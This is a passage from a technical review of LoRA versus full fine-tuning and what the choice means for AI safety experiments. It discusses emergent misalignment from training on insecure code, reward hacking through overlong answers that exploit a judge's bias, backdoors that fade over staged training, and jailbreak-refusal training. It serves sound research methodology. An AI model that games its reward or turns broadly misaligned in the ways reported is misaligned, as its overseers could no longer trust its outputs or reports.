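Biderman and colleagues recommend setting α to twice the rank r. In their test at rank 256, α = 512 did much better than α = 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines, however, kept α at 32 for all ranks and couldn't improve on it. With α = 2r, the multiplier α/r is always 2, as in the third row of the table, so going from rank 16 to rank 256 should reduce the best learning rate by a factor of four. Someone who combines α = 2r with the advice that the learning rate doesn't depend on rank will train the larger adapter at too high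 a rate. The two teams' results at rank 256 still conflict, so α belongs in the sweep when a finding depends on matching full fine-tuning.

### Why reinforcement learning may need only a tiny adapter

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the right token at every position, while a policy-gradient method such as GRPO typically learns from one reward for a whole answer. Thinking Machines argue that each answer therefore gives the model at most about one bit of information about what the grader rewards.

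For an answer y to a prompt x, the update is

$$G = \text{Adv}\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

The gradient on the right depends only on the model and its answer. Only the advantage, Adv, depends on the grader. The update can't reveal more about the reward function R than the advantage does:

$$I(G;R\,|\,\text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

I is the information the update carries about R, and H is the entropy of the advantage, the average number of bits needed to record it. For a reward of 0 or 1, H is at most about one bit, and usually less. It is 0.81 bits per answer if the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, 0.14 bits if it succeeds 98% of the time, and zero if it never succeeds.

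The run described earlier, with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each, therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could also reproduce its results.

They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, using school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH). They avoided Qwen models because they were pretrained on data that improves their mathematics. LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning within the noise, even at rank 1, and it did well over a wider range of learning rates. Attention-only adapters again learned less.

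A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a set of 103,000 harder problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. At the best learning rate for each setting, the model improved almost identically with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at every rank tested. Results on new competition problems were also similar. With both methods, the model's reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and backtrack.

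### What the one-bit argument leaves out

The bound concerns information about the reward and doesn't show that an optimizer can find a good rank-1 change. For example, large batches hurt LoRA in supervised training regardless of its capacity.

The bound also doesn't limit how far the model changes. The rest of the update comes from the model's own answers, and it can alter tone, length or unrelated knowledge without containing any information about the grader. LoRA and full fine-tuning could therefore reach the same reward but have different side effects, which safety experiments often measure.

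The derivation also assumes that an answer reveals nothing about the grader before grading. A coding agent that runs the tests itself breaks this assumption, because the test results are in its transcript. Separate rewards for intermediate steps raise the bound too. PPO's token-by-token advantages don't raise it by themselves, since the value model has learned only from earlier rewards.

Distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's probabilities, gives a signal at every token, so the information per answer can grow with the answer's length. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, describe a version in which the model is its own teacher. The model writes short notes on what went wrong in an attempt. Training then moves its probabilities for each token of a new answer towards those it would have given with the notes in its prompt. At one bit per token, 320,000 answers of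 2,000 tokens would carry 640 million bits, and storing them would take an adapter of about rank 122. The true amount is probably much smaller, because student and teacher are the same model, but the argument for using rank 1 no longer holds.

The density of the learning signal is a better guide to LoRA rank than whether the training is labeled "reinforcement learning". In *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze draws the same conclusion from the Thinking Machines results.

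### Replications and exceptions

Hugging Face repeated part of the experiment with TRL, its open-source training library. It trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems for 500 steps, both with a rank-1 LoRA adapter at a learning rate of 0.00001 and with full fine-tuning at 0.000001. The average training reward followed the same curve under both methods. This is useful support from a different model and software, but Hugging Face's guide compares only rewards during training, not scores on new problems.

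In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion. They trained a 1.5B reasoning model on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. The table gives their published averages. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the size and the direction of the weights separately.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5 |
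| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 |

Yin and colleagues tell readers to stop using LoRA for this kind of training. Their main comparison used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for every method. Under the tenfold rule, that rate can't suit both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They also tried other rates for LoRA, but only lower ones.

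Some of the published numbers also need checking. The averages are higher than the mean of the six scores listed beside them. By that mean, rank-32 LoRA scores 36.6, no better than the untrained model, and full fine-tuning scores 38.8. In the learning-rate test, the row for LoRA at 0.00001 repeats every figure from the row for another method, rsLoRA. The share of parameters listed for rank 1 is about 1/1,000 of the share for rank 32, but it should be 1/32.

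Even if one accepts the numbers, DoRA's lead over LoRA nearly disappears with a 7B model, at 55.0 to 54.8. The most useful result may be that PiSSA and MiLoRA, variants that start from the main and minor directions of the original weights, collapsed to averages of 0.2 and 18.0, respectively. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between these starting points and the way reinforcement learning changes weights. The shared learning rate may also have contributed, since Chen and colleagues found that starting values can shift the best rate more than tenfold. Either way, replacing standard LoRA with such a variant requires a new learning-rate sweep.

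*Hybrid-LoRA* (Zhang, Zhu and Lee, 2026) also reports a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B to 7B parameters. Its method uses a short test run to identify the 10% of the model least suited to LoRA, trains that part fully, and puts rank-16 adapters on the rest. This came close to full fine-tuning and beat the best purely adapter-based method by 4.36% on average. The adapters' learning rate was 25 times that of the fully trained parts, well above the usual ratio. Without a learning-rate sweep for each method, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the low rank.

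Rank 1 is interesting as a test of a theory, but it is a poor default because rank 32 needs hardly any extra memory and is less likely to limit learning.

### When LoRA hides the effect of a better reward

The exception most relevant to experimental design comes from *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO to answer medical questions. A language model judged each answer against a list of criteria. The best reward that was also tried with LoRA used two judges to score every answer, and the training ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

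| Reward | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| Two judges, disagreements dropped | 0.330 | 0.295 |

The better reward raised the score by more than 3 points out of 100 under full fine-tuning but made no difference under LoRA. A team that had run only LoRA would have concluded that the second judge was not worth paying for.

Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. A judge that marks answers from 1 to 10 supplies at most 3.3 bits per answer, so by the counting argument a small adapter should have been enough. The learning rate may have been poorly chosen, or LoRA may have real difficulty learning the finer distinctions that the second judge adds. The comparison is a brief side experiment in a paper about judges, and it can't settle the question. Elsewhere the paper gives the two-judge model a different score, 0.347, probably because that test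 used more questions and allowed longer answers.

The equal scores in the first row are also misleading. The fully fine-tuned model had learned to write very long answers, which language-model judges tend to favour, and 43% of them hit the test's 4,000-character limit, compared with only 1.4% under LoRA. When the researchers added a length penalty to full fine-tuning, its answers became almost as short as LoRA's and its score rose to 0.314. So the two models scored the same for different reasons, one because the test cut off many of its answers and the other because it had learned less from the reward. Someone studying reward hacking would have seen a clear case under full fine-tuning and hardly any under LoRA.

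### Equal scores, different weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such hidden differences in the weights themselves. Singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusts the strong directions that are already there. LoRA often adds strong new ones, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. A direction y_j of the trained matrix is an intruder if it resembles none of the original directions x_i:

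$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

where cos measures how closely two directions align and ε is a threshold chosen by the researcher. On Llama 2 7B, using the models that Biderman and colleagues had trained, intruders appeared among the ten strongest directions at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none. At rank 2,048 on mathematics they disappeared.

This fits an earlier finding by Biderman and colleagues that, in continued pretraining on code, the weight change from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter. That doesn't prove the task needs such a high rank, and on instruction data LoRA reached the same score as full fine-tuning with a lower one.

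Shuttleworth and colleagues link intruders to forgetting, the loss of abilities that the fine-tuning data doesn't exercise. In a learning-rate sweep on RoBERTa, a small, older language model, the number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.97) and had no clear relation to accuracy on the task. For Llama 2, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59. Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested the effect of weakening the strongest intruder in each matrix. In one Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, this reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, which is good evidence that intruders cause part of the forgetting.

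LoRA tends to forget less than full fine-tuning. After Biderman and colleagues trained models on code instructions, LoRA at rank 64 averaged 50.9% on three tests of common sense and science, compared with 41.4% for full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 scored almost the same as full fine-tuning. LoRA's answers were also more varied than those of the fully fine-tuned model, though less varied than the original model's.

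LoRA can forget more than full fine-tuning, as Shuttleworth and colleagues saw at high learning rates. When they fixed α at 8 instead of twice the rank, the models scored the same on the task but had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA causes a substantial loss of earlier skills. Penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for those skills recovered about 4 percentage points.

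Training in several stages can make LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. Every stage added its own intruder dimensions, and LoRA lost its earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning did, with the lowest ranks losing the most. Safety experiments often train in stages too, for instance when a team installs a backdoor and then tries to train it away. If the backdoor fades, the merged adapters may be part of the reason. RoBERTa is a small model, so a team working with a larger one could check for this effect by training the second stage on harmless data instead and seeing whether the backdoor still fades.

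### Checklist for a fair comparison

- Put adapters on all the large matrices, including the feed-forward layers and, in an MoE model, the experts.
- Start at rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning and rank 32 for reinforcement learning with one reward per answer. Repeat one run at a quarter of the rank. If the result changes, test a higher rank too.
- Sweep the learning rate separately for each method, starting LoRA at ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, extend the range. On the 10-million-token example, five rates for each method cost about $11 in computation.
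- Report α, the multiplier and the starting values along with the rank, and sweep again after changing any of them.
- Use the same data, order, batch size and number of steps for both methods, with around 32 examples per batch where possible. Compare progress by tokens, because Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA often runs slower than full fine-tuning in standard software, despite doing less arithmetic.
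- Confirm that both models learned the training task before comparing anything else. If LoRA has a higher training loss or a lower reward, the comparison says little about the behaviour under study.
- Measure what the training didn't target, such as answer length, variety over many samples and scores on unrelated tests.
- Include a pair of conditions that are known to differ under full fine-tuning. If LoRA shows no difference between them, it may be hiding other effects too.

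## Judging whether a safety finding made with LoRA holds under full fine-tuning

A safety experiment usually measures a side effect of training, such as harmful answers to questions unrelated to the training data. A LoRA finding may therefore not hold under full fine-tuning, even if the two methods score equally on the training task.

Whether a LoRA finding holds under full fine-tuning depends on the type of claim. For a claim that an effect exists, full fine-tuning only has to produce the effect at a detectable rate. For a claim about the effect's size, the rates must also be similar under both methods. For a claim about its mechanism, the same internal change must cause the effect under both methods. The mechanism matters most for defences, because a defence that blocks one cause may not work against another.

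### Emergent misalignment before the direct comparison

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) summarizes the results. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and the later GPT-4.1 about 50%. The open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, trained with rank-32 LoRA, did so only 4.7% of the time.

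Turner and colleagues then produced the effect in models from 0.5B to 32B parameters, using datasets of openly harmful text such as bad medical advice. They showed it with LoRA adapters down to rank 1 and with full fine-tuning on models up to 14B. But their full fine-tuning runs didn't use the insecure code from the original experiment, so their results don't establish how the choice of method affects a model trained on that code.

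### Insecure code under both methods

Drake and Eberstadt made that comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, using the original insecure-code data and a control set of secure answers to the same requests. For LoRA, they used rank 32, α = 64, adapters on all linear layers and a learning rate of 0.00001. For full fine-tuning, they used a learning rate of 0.00002. They trained for one epoch with both methods.

They then asked each model eight unrelated questions and sampled 800 answers. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The table gives the share of all answers that were misaligned.

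| Training | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | 1.84% | 3.41% |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | 0.06% | 0.34% |
| Full fine-tuning, good medical advice | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| Full fine-tuning, bad medical advice | 21.25% | 22.12% |

Training on insecure code produced the effect with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning, and this result held over four seeds. On the instruction-tuned model, LoRA raised the rate by 3.31 points over the secure-code control (95% interval 0.84 to 6.28). With full fine-tuning, the difference was 0.16 points, and the interval included zero.

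The medical results rule out the claim that full fine-tuning is always safer. Drake and Eberstadt did not train a LoRA model on the medical data, so the results don't show which method has the larger effect on medical advice.

The model matters too. Drake and Eberstadt note that Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by full fine-tuning on insecure code, and suggest that this training task lies closer to misaligned behaviour in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5. They can't measure that distance in GPT-4o because it is a closed model.

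### Whether both methods learned the task

The difference would mean little if one method had barely learned to write insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt measured how well LoRA learned to do this at different ranks, with one run per rank. The last row adds their full fine-tuning results.

| Method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure-code rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
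| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | at most 1.6% | 10.8% |

By this measure, the rank-32 model learned the task less well, writing insecure code at about an eighth of the rate of the fully fine-tuned model. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the coding flaws as a separate skill, so training strengthens a misaligned "persona" that the model already has and that also makes insecure code more likely. In their account, a larger adapter or full fine-tuning can learn the narrow skill directly.

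The insecure-code rate is weak evidence for this account. The fully fine-tuned control, trained only on secure code, ended at 9.7%, almost the same as the 10.8% of the model trained on insecure code. Partway through training, the control had the higher rate, 17.2% against 10.6%. The average security score of the code separates the two models better, at 32.0 for the insecure model and 37.2 for the control. Comparing the loss on held-out insecure code would have tested more directly how much the model learned under each method.

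The LoRA models may also have been undertrained. LoRA usually needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning (see the previous section), but here it had half the rate. Drake and Eberstadt used a LoRA variant that multiplies BA by α/√r, which is 11.3 at these settings, instead of the standard α/r, which would be 2. A larger multiplier lowers the best learning rate, but probably by a factor of a few, not the factor of twenty between LoRA's usual rate and the one used here.

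Undertraining alone doesn't explain why LoRA caused more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tested the fully fine-tuned model at eight points during training, starting at step 11, and never found more than 0.75% of answers misaligned. They also tried full fine-tuning at three learning rates and for one to three epochs, and no more than 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. They don't describe a similar sweep for LoRA. With a higher learning rate, a rank-32 adapter might learn the coding task better and show less broad misalignment, as the rank-64 adapter did.

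Another possible explanation is that models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which the judge can't count as a misaligned opinion. The share of prose answers fell from about 80% at rank 1 to 12% at rank 64. Misalignment also falls in the table's prose column, which largely rules out this explanation. In a test on a fully fine-tuned Coder model, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of prose from 26% to 88%, and only 2 of 114 coherent prose answers were misaligned.

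There is good evidence that full fine-tuning on this data leaves Qwen2.5-32B close to normal, but much weaker evidence that low rank causes the misalignment under LoRA. The size of the LoRA effect also depends on details unrelated to rank. For example, asking the questions in the model's normal chat format reduced the misalignment rate from 4.8% to 2.1%.

### Whether the mechanism is the same

Drake and Eberstadt looked for the persona in the model's activations. They subtracted the average activations during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones to get a direction, then measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the change caused by fine-tuning. It was +0.17 for LoRA at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64, but −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

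The change of sign suggests that full fine-tuning does something different from a very large adapter. However, the change has little to do with the code being insecure, since full fine-tuning of the instruction-tuned model gave an average cosine of −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code over four seeds. The link to misalignment is clearer for LoRA, where the cosine was positive for insecure code and near zero for secure code.

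Attempts to suppress the persona during training reduced misalignment in one setting and increased it in another. For LoRA on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from the activations throughout training, then tested the model without this intervention. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. For full fine-tuning of a 7B model on bad medical advice, they pushed the activations away from the persona direction during training. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, with an increase in all three seeds. They think training compensated for the push by strengthening the persona.

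A defence developed with LoRA could therefore backfire under full fine-tuning. These experiments don't prove that the training method caused the difference, since the dataset, the model size and the form of the intervention also changed. Running both interventions on the same model and data under each method would separate these factors.

### Agreement between two adapters

Repeating an experiment at a second LoRA rank is cheaper than full fine-tuning but a weaker check. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They used two settings, one with a single rank-1 adapter with α = 256 and the other with rank-32 adapters with α = 64 on all the usual matrices.

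In both settings, the model became misaligned in the first phase, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and stayed aligned when the risky training resumed. The safe examples seemed to have made it resistant to that training.

The cause was that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky training misaligned the model again. Both adapters had learned from the same flawed data, so comparing their results could not reveal the flaw. Full fine-tuning on that data would probably have had the same problem. A matched control dataset protects better against this kind of error and is worth having before paying for a second training method.

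Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment. It appeared in the first phase of the rank-1 run but not in the later phases, even though the model's behaviour changed in those phases too. A sign found inside one adapter may therefore not appear even in the next phase of the same run.

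### Safety training and lost abilities

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at other tasks. Two groups report that LoRA avoids most of this decline, so a study of how much safety training harms performance on other tasks could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three models of 7B to 8B parameters on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) paired with safe responses. They also tried full fine-tuning with 12,000 general examples mixed in. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that succeeded in one test, and scores on mathematics (MATH-500) and general knowledge (MMLU).

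| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.05% | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.25% | 61.4 | 68.8 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 18.30% | 45.8 | 54.5 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 32.6 | 9.3 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.30% | 42.0 | 63.4 |
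| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 45.6 | 53.5 |

LoRA made Llama almost as safe as full fine-tuning on the same data did, and the model kept nearly all of its ability. Qwen also kept its ability with LoRA, but more jailbreaks still worked on it than after full fine-tuning.

Llama's knowledge score of 9.3 is well below the 25 or so that guessing would give on MMLU's four-choice questions, so the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers. Mou and colleagues found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be excessive refusal, which a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have prevented.

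The main comparison can't test this because it reports one final result for each combination of method and data and doesn't vary the learning rate. The DPO results also suggest that LoRA sometimes preserved ability by changing the model less. On Qwen, 29.4% of jailbreaks still worked after DPO with LoRA, compared with 15.95% after DPO with full fine-tuning on the same data. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 40% and 0.05%, although full DPO also ruined that model's other scores.

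Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used a better design in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They trained three reasoning models of 7B to 14B parameters to refuse harmful requests, using full fine-tuning for 5 epochs and rank-1 LoRA for 10, and tested the models after every epoch. Plotting safety against reasoning for every checkpoint shows how well each method preserves reasoning at the same level of safety. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning scores close to the originals, with small losses on some tests, such as coding with the 14B model.

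Testing every epoch partly answers the objection that full fine-tuning ran for too long. It doesn't replace a learning-rate sweep, because a high rate can damage a model within the first epoch. Both studies give good evidence that LoRA can add refusals cheaply, but neither establishes how much ability a model would lose under well-tuned full fine-tuning.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of when LoRA should work. In a simplified linear model, they bound the damage to the original ability by

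$$\text{loss on the old task} \lesssim C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}}$$

where r is the adapter's rank, r_new the rank that the new task needs (at most r), d_old a measure of how many directions the old ability is spread over, and C a constant. Refusal seems to need very few directions and reasoning many, so the damage should be small.

The same theory predicts that full fine-tuning erases the old ability completely, because it assumes that training continues to the optimum for the new task alone. Real runs stop after a few epochs, so the theory exaggerates the contrast with LoRA. It did correctly predict an exception, in which LoRA no longer balanced safety and ability well on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct when the ability to preserve was instruction following. But this model is also much smaller than the others, which may be the real reason.

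Mou and colleagues give a related explanation. They found that the LoRA changes were almost at right angles to the main directions of the original weights, with similarities typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a low value alone doesn't indicate a special safety mechanism. New directions can also do harm, like the intruder dimensions described in the previous section.

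### A comparison with tuned learning rates

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) controlled the training settings much more tightly. They took two 400M-parameter models pretrained on the same data and trained them to label prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right and can generate text. The main comparisons used 15 seeds per method, and LoRA started at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, as is usual.

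They also decided before the runs how small a difference would count as no difference. This matters because an ordinary significance test can't show that two methods are equal. A test with few runs often finds no significant difference simply because its results are too noisy. An equivalence test instead asks whether the difference is small enough to ignore. The researcher chooses a margin δ in advance and declares the methods equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it:

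$$-\delta < \hat{d} - t\,s \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{d} + t\,s < \delta, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

Here d̂ is the difference between the two average scores, s_1 and s_2 are the standard deviations between runs, n is the number of runs per method, and t is about 1.70 for 15 runs each. Alderete and colleagues set δ at 2 percentage points.

| Comparison | LoRA | Full | Difference (90% interval) | Result |
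|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, usual rates | 82.6 | 84.6 | +2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) | Inconclusive |
| Decoder, classifier output | 78.0 | 80.8 | +2.75 (1.87 to 3.64) | Inconclusive |
| Decoder, generated label | 78.7 | 81.3 | +2.65 (1.59 to 3.70) | Inconclusive |
| Decoder, label and reason | 82.7 | 82.6 | −0.08 (−1.25 to 1.08) | Equivalent |
| Encoder, tuned rates | 84.4 | 84.1 | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) | Equivalent |

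At the usual learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points in the first three comparisons. Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder, using separate validation data. For each method, the best rate was a quarter of its usual one, and the lead disappeared after retraining at these rates.

The tenfold ratio was right, but both learning rates were four times too high. As a result, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best on the validation data, while full fine-tuning lost only 0.2. Applying the tenfold rule to an untested learning rate for full fine-tuning can therefore still put LoRA at a disadvantage.

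The training target also mattered. When the decoder learned to write a one-sentence reason after its label, LoRA gained 4.0 points and caught up with full fine-tuning. Replacing the reason with a fixed sentence of the same length brought no gain, so extra length alone didn't help. The learning rate may explain part of the improvement, because the LoRA model without reasons gained 1.67 points when retrained at half the rate.

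LoRA and full fine-tuning were equivalent on the encoder in accuracy on prompts like those in training, but this doesn't establish that they have the same side effects. At the usual rates, the decoder that generated only a label wrongly flagged 66.0% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts under LoRA and 45.7% under full fine-tuning, although the two methods' accuracy differed by less than 3 points. The gap is uncertain because these error rates varied by up to 18 points between seeds, but it still shows why a safety experiment has to test equivalence on the behaviour it studies.

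The models are also 20 times smaller than an 8B model, and labelling prompts is a much simpler task than open conversation. Alderete and colleagues did not search for the best learning rates on the decoder, which is the more similar of the two to a chat model. Their result is best read as a warning about comparing methods without tuning them, since it does not show that the methods would be equivalent on a larger model.

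### Choosing a margin for rare behaviour

An equivalence margin of 2 percentage points suits accuracies around 84% but would be too wide for emergent misalignment rates around 3%. Under that margin, a model with 1.5% misaligned answers would count as equivalent to one with 3%, despite having half the rate.

A smaller equivalence margin requires more answers. If both methods have a true misaligned-answer rate of 3%, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 1,250 answers per method for a 2-point margin and 5,000 for a 1-point margin. Generating more answers from one trained model takes little compute, but it doesn't replace more training runs, because results also vary between seeds.

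### When a full fine-tuning check is worth its price

Researchers do not need to check a LoRA finding under full fine-tuning when LoRA is the method that matters in practice, such as when they are studying what customers of a LoRA-only training service could do to a model. They also do not need the check to claim that an effect can occur, as long as the claim specifies LoRA.

Repeating an experiment with full fine-tuning is worth the cost when LoRA shows no effect, because the adapter may have learned too little. It is also worthwhile for a defence that others will use with full fine-tuning, and for any claim about an effect's size or internal cause. A cheap early check is to raise the LoRA rank. If the effect shrinks, as it did for Qwen2.5-32B, full fine-tuning may give a different result.

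For supervised experiments, the check often costs less than a day of a researcher's time. Suppose the dataset has 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in total. Testing two arms at three learning rates takes six runs. For an 8B model on three H100s, six runs of 15 minutes each, including loading and saving, cost about $18. Drake and Eberstadt used eight H100s for a 32B model, and six half-hour runs on such a node cost about $96. At Together AI's price for full fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B, six runs would cost about $40, if the company accepts the data.

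Using a smaller model for the check saves money only if the effect appears in that model. Drake and Eberstadt found at most about 2% misalignment when they trained the 7B and 14B models on insecure code with LoRA, whatever the rank. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on either model would have shown almost no misalignment under both methods, which a researcher could have mistaken for agreement. The small model should therefore show the effect under LoRA before it is used to test full fine-tuning. Bad medical advice suits a small-scale check better, since full fine-tuning on it made about 24% of a 7B model's answers misaligned.

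Safety findings from reinforcement learning or very large MoE models are harder to check. In reinforcement learning, generating the answers takes most of the time and costs about the same with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, so a full fine-tuning check costs at least as much as the original run. For a trillion-parameter MoE model, the check needs 33 eight-GPU nodes. A dense model with 8B to 32B parameters is the practical substitute in both cases, but a result from it supports only a cautious statement about the larger model.

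The comparisons described here don't cover backdoors, 4-bit training or unlearning (training a model to lose specific knowledge). Backdoor findings are worth checking with full fine-tuning because merged adapters can cause forgetting, as described in the previous section. QLoRA rounds the base model to 4 bits, and this rounding is a second possible cause of any difference from full fine-tuning, so a 16-bit LoRA run belongs between the two. In unlearning, LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged beneath the adapter, so a test of whether the knowledge returns might come out differently after full fine-tuning.

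## Deciding how many seeds and settings to run, and pricing the whole study

Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave quite differently. With one run per arm, a researcher can't tell whether a difference between arms comes from the training data or from chance. Repeating each arm with different seeds can show which, but it multiplies the cost, as does every extra learning rate, dataset or model.

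### What changes with the seed

The seed sets the order of the training examples, and therefore which ones share a batch and which come last. With LoRA, it also sets the random starting values of the matrix A. Full fine-tuning starts from the same weights every time, so data order is usually the main difference between runs with different seeds.

Reinforcement learning adds randomness because the model samples its own training data. If two runs differ by one sampled token, the answer's reward can differ, and so can the next update. From then on, the runs train on answers from different policies.

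Evaluation is random too if the model samples its answers. Asking more questions averages out this randomness but leaves the differences between trained models. With k training runs per arm and n answers from each trained model, the variance of an arm's average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{k\,n}$$

Suppose 10% of answers are misaligned, the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the researcher samples 800 answers per model. With one run, the standard error of the estimated rate is 2.3 points. Sampling ten times as many answers from that run would reduce it only to 2.0, while four runs with 800 answers each would reduce it to 1.1.

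### How much results vary between seeds

The largest test of emergent misalignment on open models used only two seeds. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used rank-32 LoRA to train 12 models of 4B to 671B parameters separately on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. A judge model rated the alignment of 720 sentence completions from each trained model on a scale of 0 to 10. For each model where at least one seed showed misalignment, the table shows how far the insecure-code version scored below its secure-code control.

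| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models showed the effect with both seeds. A team using only seed 100 would have reported two affected models, while one using only seed 200 would have reported five. With seed 200, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was significantly better aligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

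The count of two in 12 is still rough. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance with seed 100 (p = 0.051), so the results from its two seeds may not really differ. More seeds might show a small effect in several of the other models.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one at which the insecure model did not differ significantly from its control. At that checkpoint, the models in the seven runs that ended misaligned had learned 93% of the coding task on average. They conclude that stopping early can prevent emergent misalignment. But the stopping point depends on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other, when the model had learned only 75% of the task. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe, for the reasons given in the previous section about equivalence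 tests.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions, using five seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made both models substantially more harmful with every dataset, so that finding is reliable, but the size of the effect is much less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs, the share of fulfilled requests ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. The range of five random draws averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so the standard deviation here is around 4 percentage points. Sampling the answers to 440 questions can account for a standard deviation of at most about 2 points.

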